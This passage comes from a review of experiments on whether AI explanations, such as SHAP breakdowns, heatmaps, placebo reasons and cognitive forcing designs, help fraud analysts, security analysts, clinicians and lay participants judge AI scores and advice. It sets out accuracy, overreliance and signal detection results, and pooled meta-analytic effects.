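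Accuracy would again have been a poor measure, because someone who approved every payment without reviewing it would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. If all payments had the same value, that person would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, while the analysts lost 9% to 12%.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Legitimate payments declined |
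|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 77% | 49% | 19% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82% | 49% | 12% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 82% | 38% | 11% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 81% | 41% | 12% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83% | 39% | 8% |
| Data, score and random factors | 9.0% | 56 s | 83% | 39% | 10% |
| Data, score and irrelevant factors | 9.7% | 62 s | 81% | 30% | 10% |

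The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from analysts asking for help less often. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, and Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the decision time for each one. Accuracy rose significantly because analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. The revenue lost did not change significantly because analysts missed fraud, the costlier error, as often as before.

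Explanations slowed the analysts down, significantly so with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. No explainer significantly improved any measure of correct decisions. However, each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts declined 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP, a difference of about eight frauds that could be chance. The experiment is strong evidence against a large benefit, but it cannot rule out a small benefit or even considerable harm.

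### Random and irrelevant reasons

Amarasinghe and colleagues included placebo explanations because people may respond to being shown an explanation, whatever it contains, just as patients may respond to the act of taking a pill. In one condition, the panel listed features chosen at random. In another, it listed true but irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the card number or the seconds in the payment time, each marked at random as raising or lowering the risk.

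The analysts decided about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones, which undermines any claim that the content of the real explanations improved decisions. Without the placebo conditions, the experiment could not have separated the effect of that content from the effect of adding a panel to the screen.

The content of the explanations did affect how confident the analysts felt. With the score alone, they said they were sure of 24% of their decisions. This rose to 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, although the increase with TreeSHAP was not significant. With random or irrelevant factors, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone. They also rated the available information much worse than when they had only the transaction data, even though they could still see that data.

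The analysts could tell sensible reasons from nonsense, and only sensible ones made them more confident. This counts against the theory that any neat list of reasons makes a system look trustworthy. But the extra confidence did not come with better decisions or fewer escalations. The analysts also did not escalate more often when they saw nonsense, escalating only 1.2% of payments with random factors and 1.6% of those with irrelevant ones.

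The analysts may have stopped reading the panel, because the placebo conditions came last. One analyst reported abandoning explanations that made no sense and working much faster as a result.

### Why the two fraud experiments disagree

With the score alone, the analysts were least accurate in the first experiment and among the most accurate in the second. The share of fraud explains part of the disagreement. In the first experiment, half the payments were fraudulent, and the analysts were most accurate with data only. If they had declined the same percentages of frauds and of legitimate payments in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% with data only, 72% with the score alone, and between 78% and 80% with the three explainers.

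The score-only condition would still come last, so something else must explain its improvement in the second experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unnatural queue may have impaired the analysts' judgement, because it contained far more fraud than they expected. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since the poor result with the score alone came from only 200 payments. The option to escalate may also have helped by removing some of the hardest cases.

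Both experiments presented the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so the effects of what was on the screen can't be separated from those of anything that changed over time, such as practice or boredom. Practice probably accounts for some of the time that the score appeared to save. It cannot explain why analysts slowed down when explanations were added, so that finding is more secure, although people also need time to get used to a new panel. Analysts were slowest with TreeSHAP, the first explainer they saw, which is consistent with their needing time to adjust.

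Amarasinghe and colleagues collected thousands of decisions, but from only three analysts, so a single analyst who disliked explanations would make up a third of the sample. They adjusted their results for differences in the analysts' speed and accuracy, but this cannot show how other analysts would have reacted. The three were the organisation's entire staff for this work, however, so the results describe that team well.

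### Eight versions of the Shapley value

A more recent experiment had more participants and did not use a fixed order. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets on pregnancy risks, credit, income and card fraud, and supervised models scored them. Participants saw the score and, in most cases, a bar chart of the four largest contributions with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The researchers randomised whether participants saw an explanation and which of eight versions of the Shapley value it used. The versions differed only in how they filled in absent features.

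None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. They multiplied the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 0.76 to 1.19. These estimates are too imprecise to show that explanations are useless. For the best explanation, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so someone who is right 70% of the time without it might be right between 66% and 80% of the time with it.

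Three versions of the breakdown did raise the odds of a higher confidence rating, by around half. The increase was largest for the version that fills in absent features in line with the known ones. Participants found another version clearest, one that treats all absent features as unrelated. Reviewers never see how a version handles absent features, but this choice affected how clear and convincing they found the breakdown.

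Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. This claim goes further than their evidence, which shows that the participants' extra confidence was unjustified but not that they followed the score more often or checked the case less carefully.

They also tested whether computational measures of explanation quality predict how people respond to an explanation. Higher scores for faithfulness and stability were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the anomaly score on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume that short lists are easier to use. A vendor therefore cannot use good results on such measures as evidence that a breakdown will help reviewers.

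### Right scores and wrong scores

None of these experiments reports acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs separately, which a test of blind trust requires. Weerts and colleagues could have done so, because each of their alerts was either correct or wrong, but they reported only overall accuracy. If half the alerts were correct, a student could reach 60% accuracy by accepting 60% of the correct alerts and 40% of the wrong ones, or by accepting 90% and 70%. If seeing factor contributions had moved students from the first pattern to the second, they would have become far more trusting, but the equivalence test would have found no change.

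The two fraud experiments report results for frauds and legitimate payments, which is different from reporting them for right and wrong scores. A score in the uncertain middle range does not give a clear verdict that could be right or wrong. One way round this is to treat every payment in the queue as an alert, and a decision to decline it as accepting the alert. H is then the share of frauds declined, and F is the share of legitimate payments declined. Applied to the experiment with 15% fraud, the signal detection formulas give:

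| What the analysts saw | Discrimination (d′) | Leaning towards rejecting alerts (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| Score and real explanation | 0.93 to 1.12 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Score and placebo explanation | 0.78 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 |

By this measure, analysts dismissed more alerts when they saw explanations, real and false alike, and did not get better at telling the two apart. The share of payments they declined fell significantly, from 17% with the score alone to 14% with TreeSHAP and 12% with LIME. This looks more like general distrust of the alerts than uncritical acceptance of them. But the content of the explanations probably did not cause the drop, because analysts also declined fewer payments when the factors were random or irrelevant. They may have grown more lenient as the experiment went on.

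The calculation also leaves out one form of blind trust. An analyst may approve a fraudulent payment because a score near the bottom of the range reassured them. The table counts this as rejecting an alert, although the analyst relied on a misleading score.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured how far each score was from the truth. Participants decided correctly less often as the error grew, and this effect was very strong. Their confidence fell much less. Some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable, since cases that a model scores badly are often hard for people too. The researchers adjusted for the score's error but did not report whether explanations made people more or less likely to follow a wrong score. They have published the individual reviews, so others could make that comparison.

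One small experiment does separate a classifier's correct outputs from its wrong ones. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system, to classify network alerts by type of attack. The screen showed SHAP contributions for and against each type, without recommending an answer. Participants could see all of an alert's features in one condition, and in the other only those selected by an assistant program that had learned from simulated investigations. Each condition had two alerts that a classifier had judged correctly (a real attack and a harmless event) and two that it had judged wrongly (a false alarm and a missed attack).

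| Alert | Correct with all features | Correct with selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly detected | 85% | 100% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 92% | 100% |
| False alarm | 0% | 54% |
| Missed attack | 85% | 92% |

When shown all the features, none of the 13 participants recognised the false alarm, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 65%. When shown the selected features, seven of them recognised it.

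The experiment cannot show whether the contributions caused the failure, because participants apparently saw contributions in both conditions, as a long breakdown in one and a short breakdown in the other. The short breakdown also came from a different classifier, trained only on the selected features. By itself, that classifier was right about every missed attack in the experiment and one of the three false alarms, so participants may have improved because they had better evidence rather than less to read. Each percentage in the table comes from just 13 answers.

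### Security analysts and unsupervised detectors

Experiments with professional security analysts are even rarer. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on how to present a model's confidence to analysts, reports that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four explanation styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person reviewed 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations, four in each style, and the order of the styles varied between people.

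| Style | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% |
| Statement of what would change the recommendation | 78% |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% |

None of these styles shows factor contributions, and every condition included some explanation. The confidence bar comes closest to a score alone, so the table suggests that reasons can help if they take a form other than factor contributions. For instance, if an explanation says that the alert would have had a lower priority had the sender's address not been on a list of known threats, an analyst can check the list. This fits the theory that explanations help when people can verify them.

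Rajhans acknowledges that the result is preliminary, because each figure comes from only 96 decisions. Rajhans also did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. Participants changed their initial judgement most often with the combined style, in 23% of cases. Rajhans calls these reversals justified, but the measure counts every change, including those from a right answer to a wrong one.

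Poinkar and Kazi (2026) report much larger benefits in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres*. They report that 24 professional security analysts needed 47 seconds per alert when they saw only the model's label, 15 seconds with SHAP values added, and 8 seconds when they also saw what would have changed the label. These figures deserve little weight, because Poinkar and Kazi do not say whether they varied the order of the three conditions and do not give the analysts' accuracy in each. They also report that adding SHAP raised the classifier's own accuracy from 97.12% to 97.18%, but SHAP describes a prediction the model has already made, so it cannot make that prediction more accurate.

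All these experiments explained supervised models or AI recommendations. No published experiment appears to compare reviewers with and without factor contributions for the anomaly scores of an unsupervised detector. Researchers who build such explanations usually haven't tested them this way. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) combines an isolation forest with SHAP to find unusual entries in synthetic logs of health data exchange, and leaves the effects on reviewers' workload and trust to future research. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts from a detector that looks for unusual chains of events on a computer. To show that its explanations are useful, it compares one attack's alert with and without the explanation, but it doesn't test analysts' decisions.

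The fraud results may not apply to anomaly detectors. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the retailer's model had picked up signs of fraud that the analysts already knew, so they learned little from its explanations. An anomaly detector can flag a combination that no analyst has learned to look for, and a breakdown of the score by factor could then be more informative. But analysts would have to find out whether the rare combination matters, usually in a queue with a much smaller share of real threats than the 15% in the fraud experiment.

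## Experiments on explained AI advice in other tasks, and their pooled results

Researchers have run much larger experiments on tasks unrelated to alerts, such as pricing used cars or reading chest X-rays. In most of them, the advice came from a supervised model or a language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about anomaly scores. But some of them report separately how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, which the fraud experiments did not.

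### Two verdicts on a used car

A system that combines several detectors can show each detector's result beside the total. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran the closest test so far of how showing separate results affects decisions. They asked 240 adults who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, had judged each car three times, once from its photos, once from its specifications (such as age and mileage), and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict as advice.

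One group of 60 saw only this advice. The other three groups also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

| Shown with the advice | Accuracy | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
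| Separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.8% | 0.23 | −0.47 |
| Written explanation | 63.9% | 71.8% | 60.0% | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| Verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

The last two columns use the earlier signal detection formulas, in which d′ measures discrimination and a more negative c means greater willingness to accept. Willingness to accept rose clearly from the plainest display to the richest, but discrimination hardly changed. Assuming independent decisions, the 95% interval for the change in d′ is about −0.2 to 0.3, so a modest improvement remains possible.

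Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, the separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but also reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by about as much, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but overrides of wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be due to chance.

Accuracy rose anyway because the AI was better at the task than the participants. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups. The separate verdicts raised accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points, which narrowly missed significance in the test Mishra and colleagues had preregistered (p = 0.074). Explanations raised it by 2.9 points, which was significant (p = 0.025).

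### Agreement as a reason to accept

The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues had expected them to help most when they conflicted, because people would see that the AI's evidence was mixed.

| | Verdicts agree, hidden | Verdicts agree, shown | Verdicts conflict, hidden | Verdicts conflict, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
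| Accepted wrong advice | 62.5% | 75.0% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Agreement between the verdicts did not indicate whether the advice was right, because Mishra and colleagues had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether the two verdicts on a car agreed or conflicted. Yet people who saw two matching verdicts accepted more of the right advice and even more of the wrong advice.

One explanation is that people counted the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from the same model, which may make the same mistake twice. The experiment does not establish this, because people might have had other reasons to find agreement reassuring.

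It is also unclear why people ignored conflict. The screen did not show what a conflict meant for the reliability of the advice, and each written explanation gave reasons only for its own verdict. Participants never found out whether their answers were right, so they couldn't learn from experience which signs to take seriously. Mishra and colleagues also did not record whether people looked at the separate verdicts on each car, so some participants may have missed the conflict.

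An important objection is that the experiment removed the link between agreement and accuracy, which is what makes agreement useful. In real systems, detectors that use different data may well be right more often when they agree. Suppose that two detectors agree on half of all cases, and that the advice is right 90% of the time when they agree and 60% when they conflict. If people accepted advice at the rates in the table, showing the verdicts would raise d′ from 0.39 to 0.51, so the habit that gave them no advantage in the experiment would help them tell right advice from wrong.

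Whether the habit helps therefore depends on how often the system's advice is right. At the rates in the table, showing that two verdicts agree improves accuracy on those cases if the advice is right more than about 58% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 7 percentage points. In an alert queue where only 8% of alerts are real, and where detectors agree on false alarms as readily as on real threats, accuracy would fall by about 11 points. Reviewers in such a queue would probably accept far fewer alerts than these participants did, so the 11-point estimate is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

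### Breakdowns of car prices

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested actual factor contributions, also on used cars. Its 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw a supervised model's verdict, and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw a SHAP breakdown of the verdict. The model was 98% accurate, so Matschak and colleagues altered some of the data until it was wrong on half the cars.

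They counted harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. The published correlations imply the following averages per person:

| | Without breakdown | With breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful switches | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Helpful switches | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Harmful switches rose more than helpful ones, but a sample of 200 is too small to rule out chance for either increase. The larger number of harmful switches also does not prove that people were worse at recognising bad advice. A harmful switch is possible only if the first answer was right, so people who usually start with the right answer have more chances to make one.

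Matschak and colleagues base their case for harm mostly on a questionnaire that participants completed after the task. People who had seen breakdowns rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both ratings were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with the same competence and responsibility ratings, however, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also lulls them into trusting it.

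This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw breakdowns. A person who had just accepted the AI's answer several times might well have called it competent afterwards. A simpler reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. When all the paths in the statistical model are added together, perceived transparency has almost the same association with harmful switches (0.173) as with helpful ones (0.174).

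### An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms

An earlier series of experiments tested whether people notice a model's large errors when they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a supervised model. The model was a weighted sum, the easiest kind to explain. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the model's prediction, and some participants also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

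On ordinary apartments, people followed a transparent model with two factors about as closely as an opaque one with eight. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, more information made people accept more advice. In the apartment experiment, people would have done better to follow either model more closely, because their own adjustments made the estimates worse on average.

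The last apartments were unusual. The model overpriced one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Anyone who could see the weights could work out that the bathrooms alone had added more than a million dollars. Yet people who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted the direction of this effect in the first experiment. They did predict it in the second, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, and they found it again. The test statistics imply an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

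They suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the transparent model no longer did any harm. But this also gave people their own first estimate to hold on to. In the first two experiments, participants had first guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the weights guessed well, which may have anchored them on a price that was too high.

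The fourth experiment distinguished between these explanations by dropping the guess. The transparent model did harm again, so anchoring on a guess was not necessary for the effect. Some participants also saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and the difference between the transparent and opaque models largely disappeared. This supports the distraction explanation, although the message identified exactly what was unusual, which designers can do only if they know it themselves.

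Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect such outliers, which would in effect be an anomaly detector that warns people when not to rely on a supervised model. The experiments tested only one kind of model on a few unusual apartments, with participants who were not property experts. Participants also saw general weights instead of a separate breakdown for each apartment. Still, a breakdown is unlikely to make a flaw more visible than this one was, and many people missed it.

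### Clinicians with a biased model

Professionals can also miss visible flaws. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians biased models to test whether explanations would protect them. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

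The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations for biased models pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This seems a good test of whether explanations expose bad reasoning. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2023), a British charity, biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations did not prevent the harm.

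Accuracy was 4.4 points higher with an unbiased model and explanations than with no AI. The predictions could have produced some or all of this gain, so the comparison does not show how much the explanations contributed. The failure with the biased models is more informative, because it contradicts the expectation that experts will reject a prediction when they can see it rests on the wrong evidence. The clinicians may not have recognised the highlighted areas as irrelevant, or may have paid them little attention.

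### Circuit boards and X-rays

The best evidence on the other side comes from factory workers and radiologists doing tasks from their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), workers at a Siemens factory approved or rejected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting where the board differed from a faultless one.

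The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of bad and good cases that a person judges correctly, so nobody could score well by approving every board. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the help of a supervised score. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Senoner and colleagues preregistered both experiments and collected more than 15,000 judgements in total.

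The heatmaps on the circuit boards come closer to explaining an anomaly score than anything in the car or apartment experiments, since they mark departures from a normal product. But they highlight places in a picture, whereas a breakdown divides a score among factors. A worker can look at a highlighted spot and find that a component is missing. Workers have only about ten seconds for each board, so narrowing the search helps them a great deal. This fits the theory that explanations work when they make an answer quick to check.

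The workers' better performance does not show that they became more sceptical of wrong scores. With a cut-off of 90, their score had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, which corresponds to 5 wrong verdicts in 200. The radiologists' score was wrong on 5 of the 50 X-rays. Both groups could therefore have improved by following the score more often, without recognising any more of its errors. Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help people both to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones, but the overall gain could have come from either.

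Other medical experiments have had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with plain AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change. An earlier experiment with similar explanations, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that AI predictions raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but explanations brought no significant further gain.

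Heatmaps do not always help specialists either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was too small to distinguish from chance.

Two further experiments looked more directly at wrong advice, and both had results that favour explanations. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved them towards the right answer. An explanation can therefore help someone who disagrees with its conclusion, perhaps by making them reconsider the evidence.

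*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) tested a tool that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After wrong advice, people's confidence in their diagnosis fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without. After correct advice, it rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without. Confidence moved further in the appropriate direction with explanations in both cases, as would be expected if they made people selectively sceptical. But the estimates are very uncertain, and a change in confidence does not always change the diagnosis.

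### Pooled effects on accuracy

Pooling experiments makes small average effects easier to detect, but Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Compared with AI advice alone, adding explanations improved performance by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). They estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations might considerably help or harm performance, depending on the setting.

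Haag (2026) also pooled results from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The comparison between explained and unexplained advice covered 7,706 people. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts had, and tasks that asked for a number, such as estimating apartment prices. The pooled result therefore adds to the evidence from those experiments.

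| Comparison with unexplained AI advice | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Changes that would alter the output | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

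An average effect of 0.09 standard deviations is small. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of that size amounts to about one percentage point. People with explained advice outperformed people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, or about six points on the same scale. Most of that benefit probably comes from the advice rather than the explanations.

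Even the small gain is doubtful. The weakest studies found the largest effects, and the average effect in studies with a low risk of bias was not statistically significant. When the four studies with a high risk of bias were excluded, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Haag found no sign of publication bias, so low study quality is more likely to have inflated the estimate.

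Of the three kinds of explanation, only feature attribution, which includes factor breakdowns, had a significant benefit on its own. However, the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another, and the same benefit falls within the confidence intervals for the other two, which give examples or show what changes would alter the output. The results therefore do not show that factor breakdowns work better than the alternatives.

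### Why accuracy cannot reveal blind trust

Suppose that the system is right with probability p, and that H and F are again the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept. When an explanation changes these shares, accuracy changes by:

p × (change in H) − (1 − p) × (change in F)

In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the richest display raised H by 9.6 percentage points and F by 8.4. The advice was right 75% of the time, so accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. If the advice had been right only 25% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points.

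Haag's average could therefore hide a modest rise in blind trust. When advice is right 75% of the time, people gain one point of accuracy if they accept two percentage points more of all advice, whether right or wrong. They could also gain a point by recognising slightly more errors. When advice is right half the time, as in the experiment by Matschak and colleagues, accepting more of all advice does not change accuracy. An average over experiments with different rates of correct advice mixes these cases. Haag acknowledges that accuracy does not measure whether people's trust matches the system's reliability.

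Some experiments could not have detected blind trust. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was right. A participant who accepted all the advice would have been right every time, so the improvement in accuracy is not evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice.

### Explainability and trust

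Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The correlation is statistically clear but weak, with differences in explainability accounting for only about 4% of the variance in trust.

A correlation also doesn't show that adding an explanation causes trust, because someone who likes a system may describe it as both understandable and trustworthy. Matschak and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising who saw a breakdown. They found a correlation of only 0.097 between seeing one and trusting the AI's competence, which could easily be chance in their sample. Atf and Lewis combined very different systems and explanations, so their average is weak evidence about factor breakdowns in particular.

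Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and people do not always act on the trust they report. In the first apartment experiment, participants' confidence was a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for the transparent model with two factors than for the opaque one with eight. But their own price estimates were equally close to both models' predictions.

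## Experiments that change what the reviewer sees and when

Most displays in the experiments so far showed the system's output and the reasons for it together. Designers can change the order, show evidence against the output as well as for it, or add something other than reasons. Some of these changes are supported only by argument. Others have experimental support, but the experiments used supervised models, language models or simulated AI systems instead of anomaly detectors.

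### Judging before seeing the score

Cognitive forcing is meant to reduce anchoring by making people think before they see or accept the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people, who had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it with something similar in flavour.

A simulated AI suggested ingredient swaps and listed how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient in the photo with the most carbohydrates. In one of the three forcing designs, participants answered first and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

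| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Explained suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (implied) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With forcing, the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong more than tripled, but people still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, probably because people also rejected more of the right suggestions (last row, calculated from the others). By the earlier signal detection formulas, discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and people became less willing to accept suggestions in general. These values are rough because the formulas assume two options and the task had about ten.

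In the earlier queue of nine real threats and 100 false alarms, the same changes would lead reviewers to confirm 16 fewer false alarms per queue and miss about one more threat in every two queues. The 30-second forced wait would also add 55 minutes to the work. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a designer has no reason from this experiment to prefer the wait to a button that takes a second to click. Participants rated the forcing designs slightly more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale).

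Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. But in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), questioning an AI's assumptions during a writing task reduced overreliance without adding mental load. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) review designs in which people answer first and cite several studies suggesting that people's gains may come from agreeing more with the AI, even when it is wrong, rather than from thinking more critically.

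Alerts pose two further problems. An analyst who opens an alert already knows that the system flagged the event, so hiding the score conceals only how high it was. A team could remove this cue by mixing unflagged events into the queue, but that idea is supported only by argument and would add review time. The second problem is that the screen may lack the information needed to find an error. The overlooked ingredient was visible in the photo, so people could find it by looking harder. The original screen for the VPN login doesn't show that the company has a new VPN, and an analyst can't learn this by thinking harder about the bars.

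### Evidence for and against

A breakdown explains one score. Miller proposed a different approach, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person chooses a possible explanation of the case and asks the system for the evidence for and against it. The system need not recommend anything. With the VPN login, an analyst could examine "stolen password" and then "new company VPN".

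Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a display from the weight of evidence, which compares how common a fact is under one explanation with how common it is under the alternatives:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact given this explanation) ÷ P(fact given the alternatives)]

Suppose 60% of logins with stolen passwords come from a new country, compared with 2% of ordinary logins. The weight in favour of theft is log(0.60 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.4, which is strong evidence. But if the only alternative is an employee on a business trip, and 50% of business-trip logins come from a new country, the weight falls to log(0.60 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.2. The factor with the longest bar in the breakdown therefore hardly helps distinguish a thief from a traveller. An unsupervised detector cannot calculate these weights by itself, because they require past logins with known causes.

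Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong on half the houses. One group saw its prediction and the evidence for and against that prediction. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels, also without a prediction.

| Display | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ | c |
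|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence on every option, prediction hidden | 53% | 24% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Hiding the prediction made people agree with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding evidence on the other options restored much of the agreement with right predictions but almost none with wrong ones. This is consistent with selective scepticism, and it took no extra time. The last two columns are approximate because people who could not see a prediction could agree with it only by reaching the same answer on their own.

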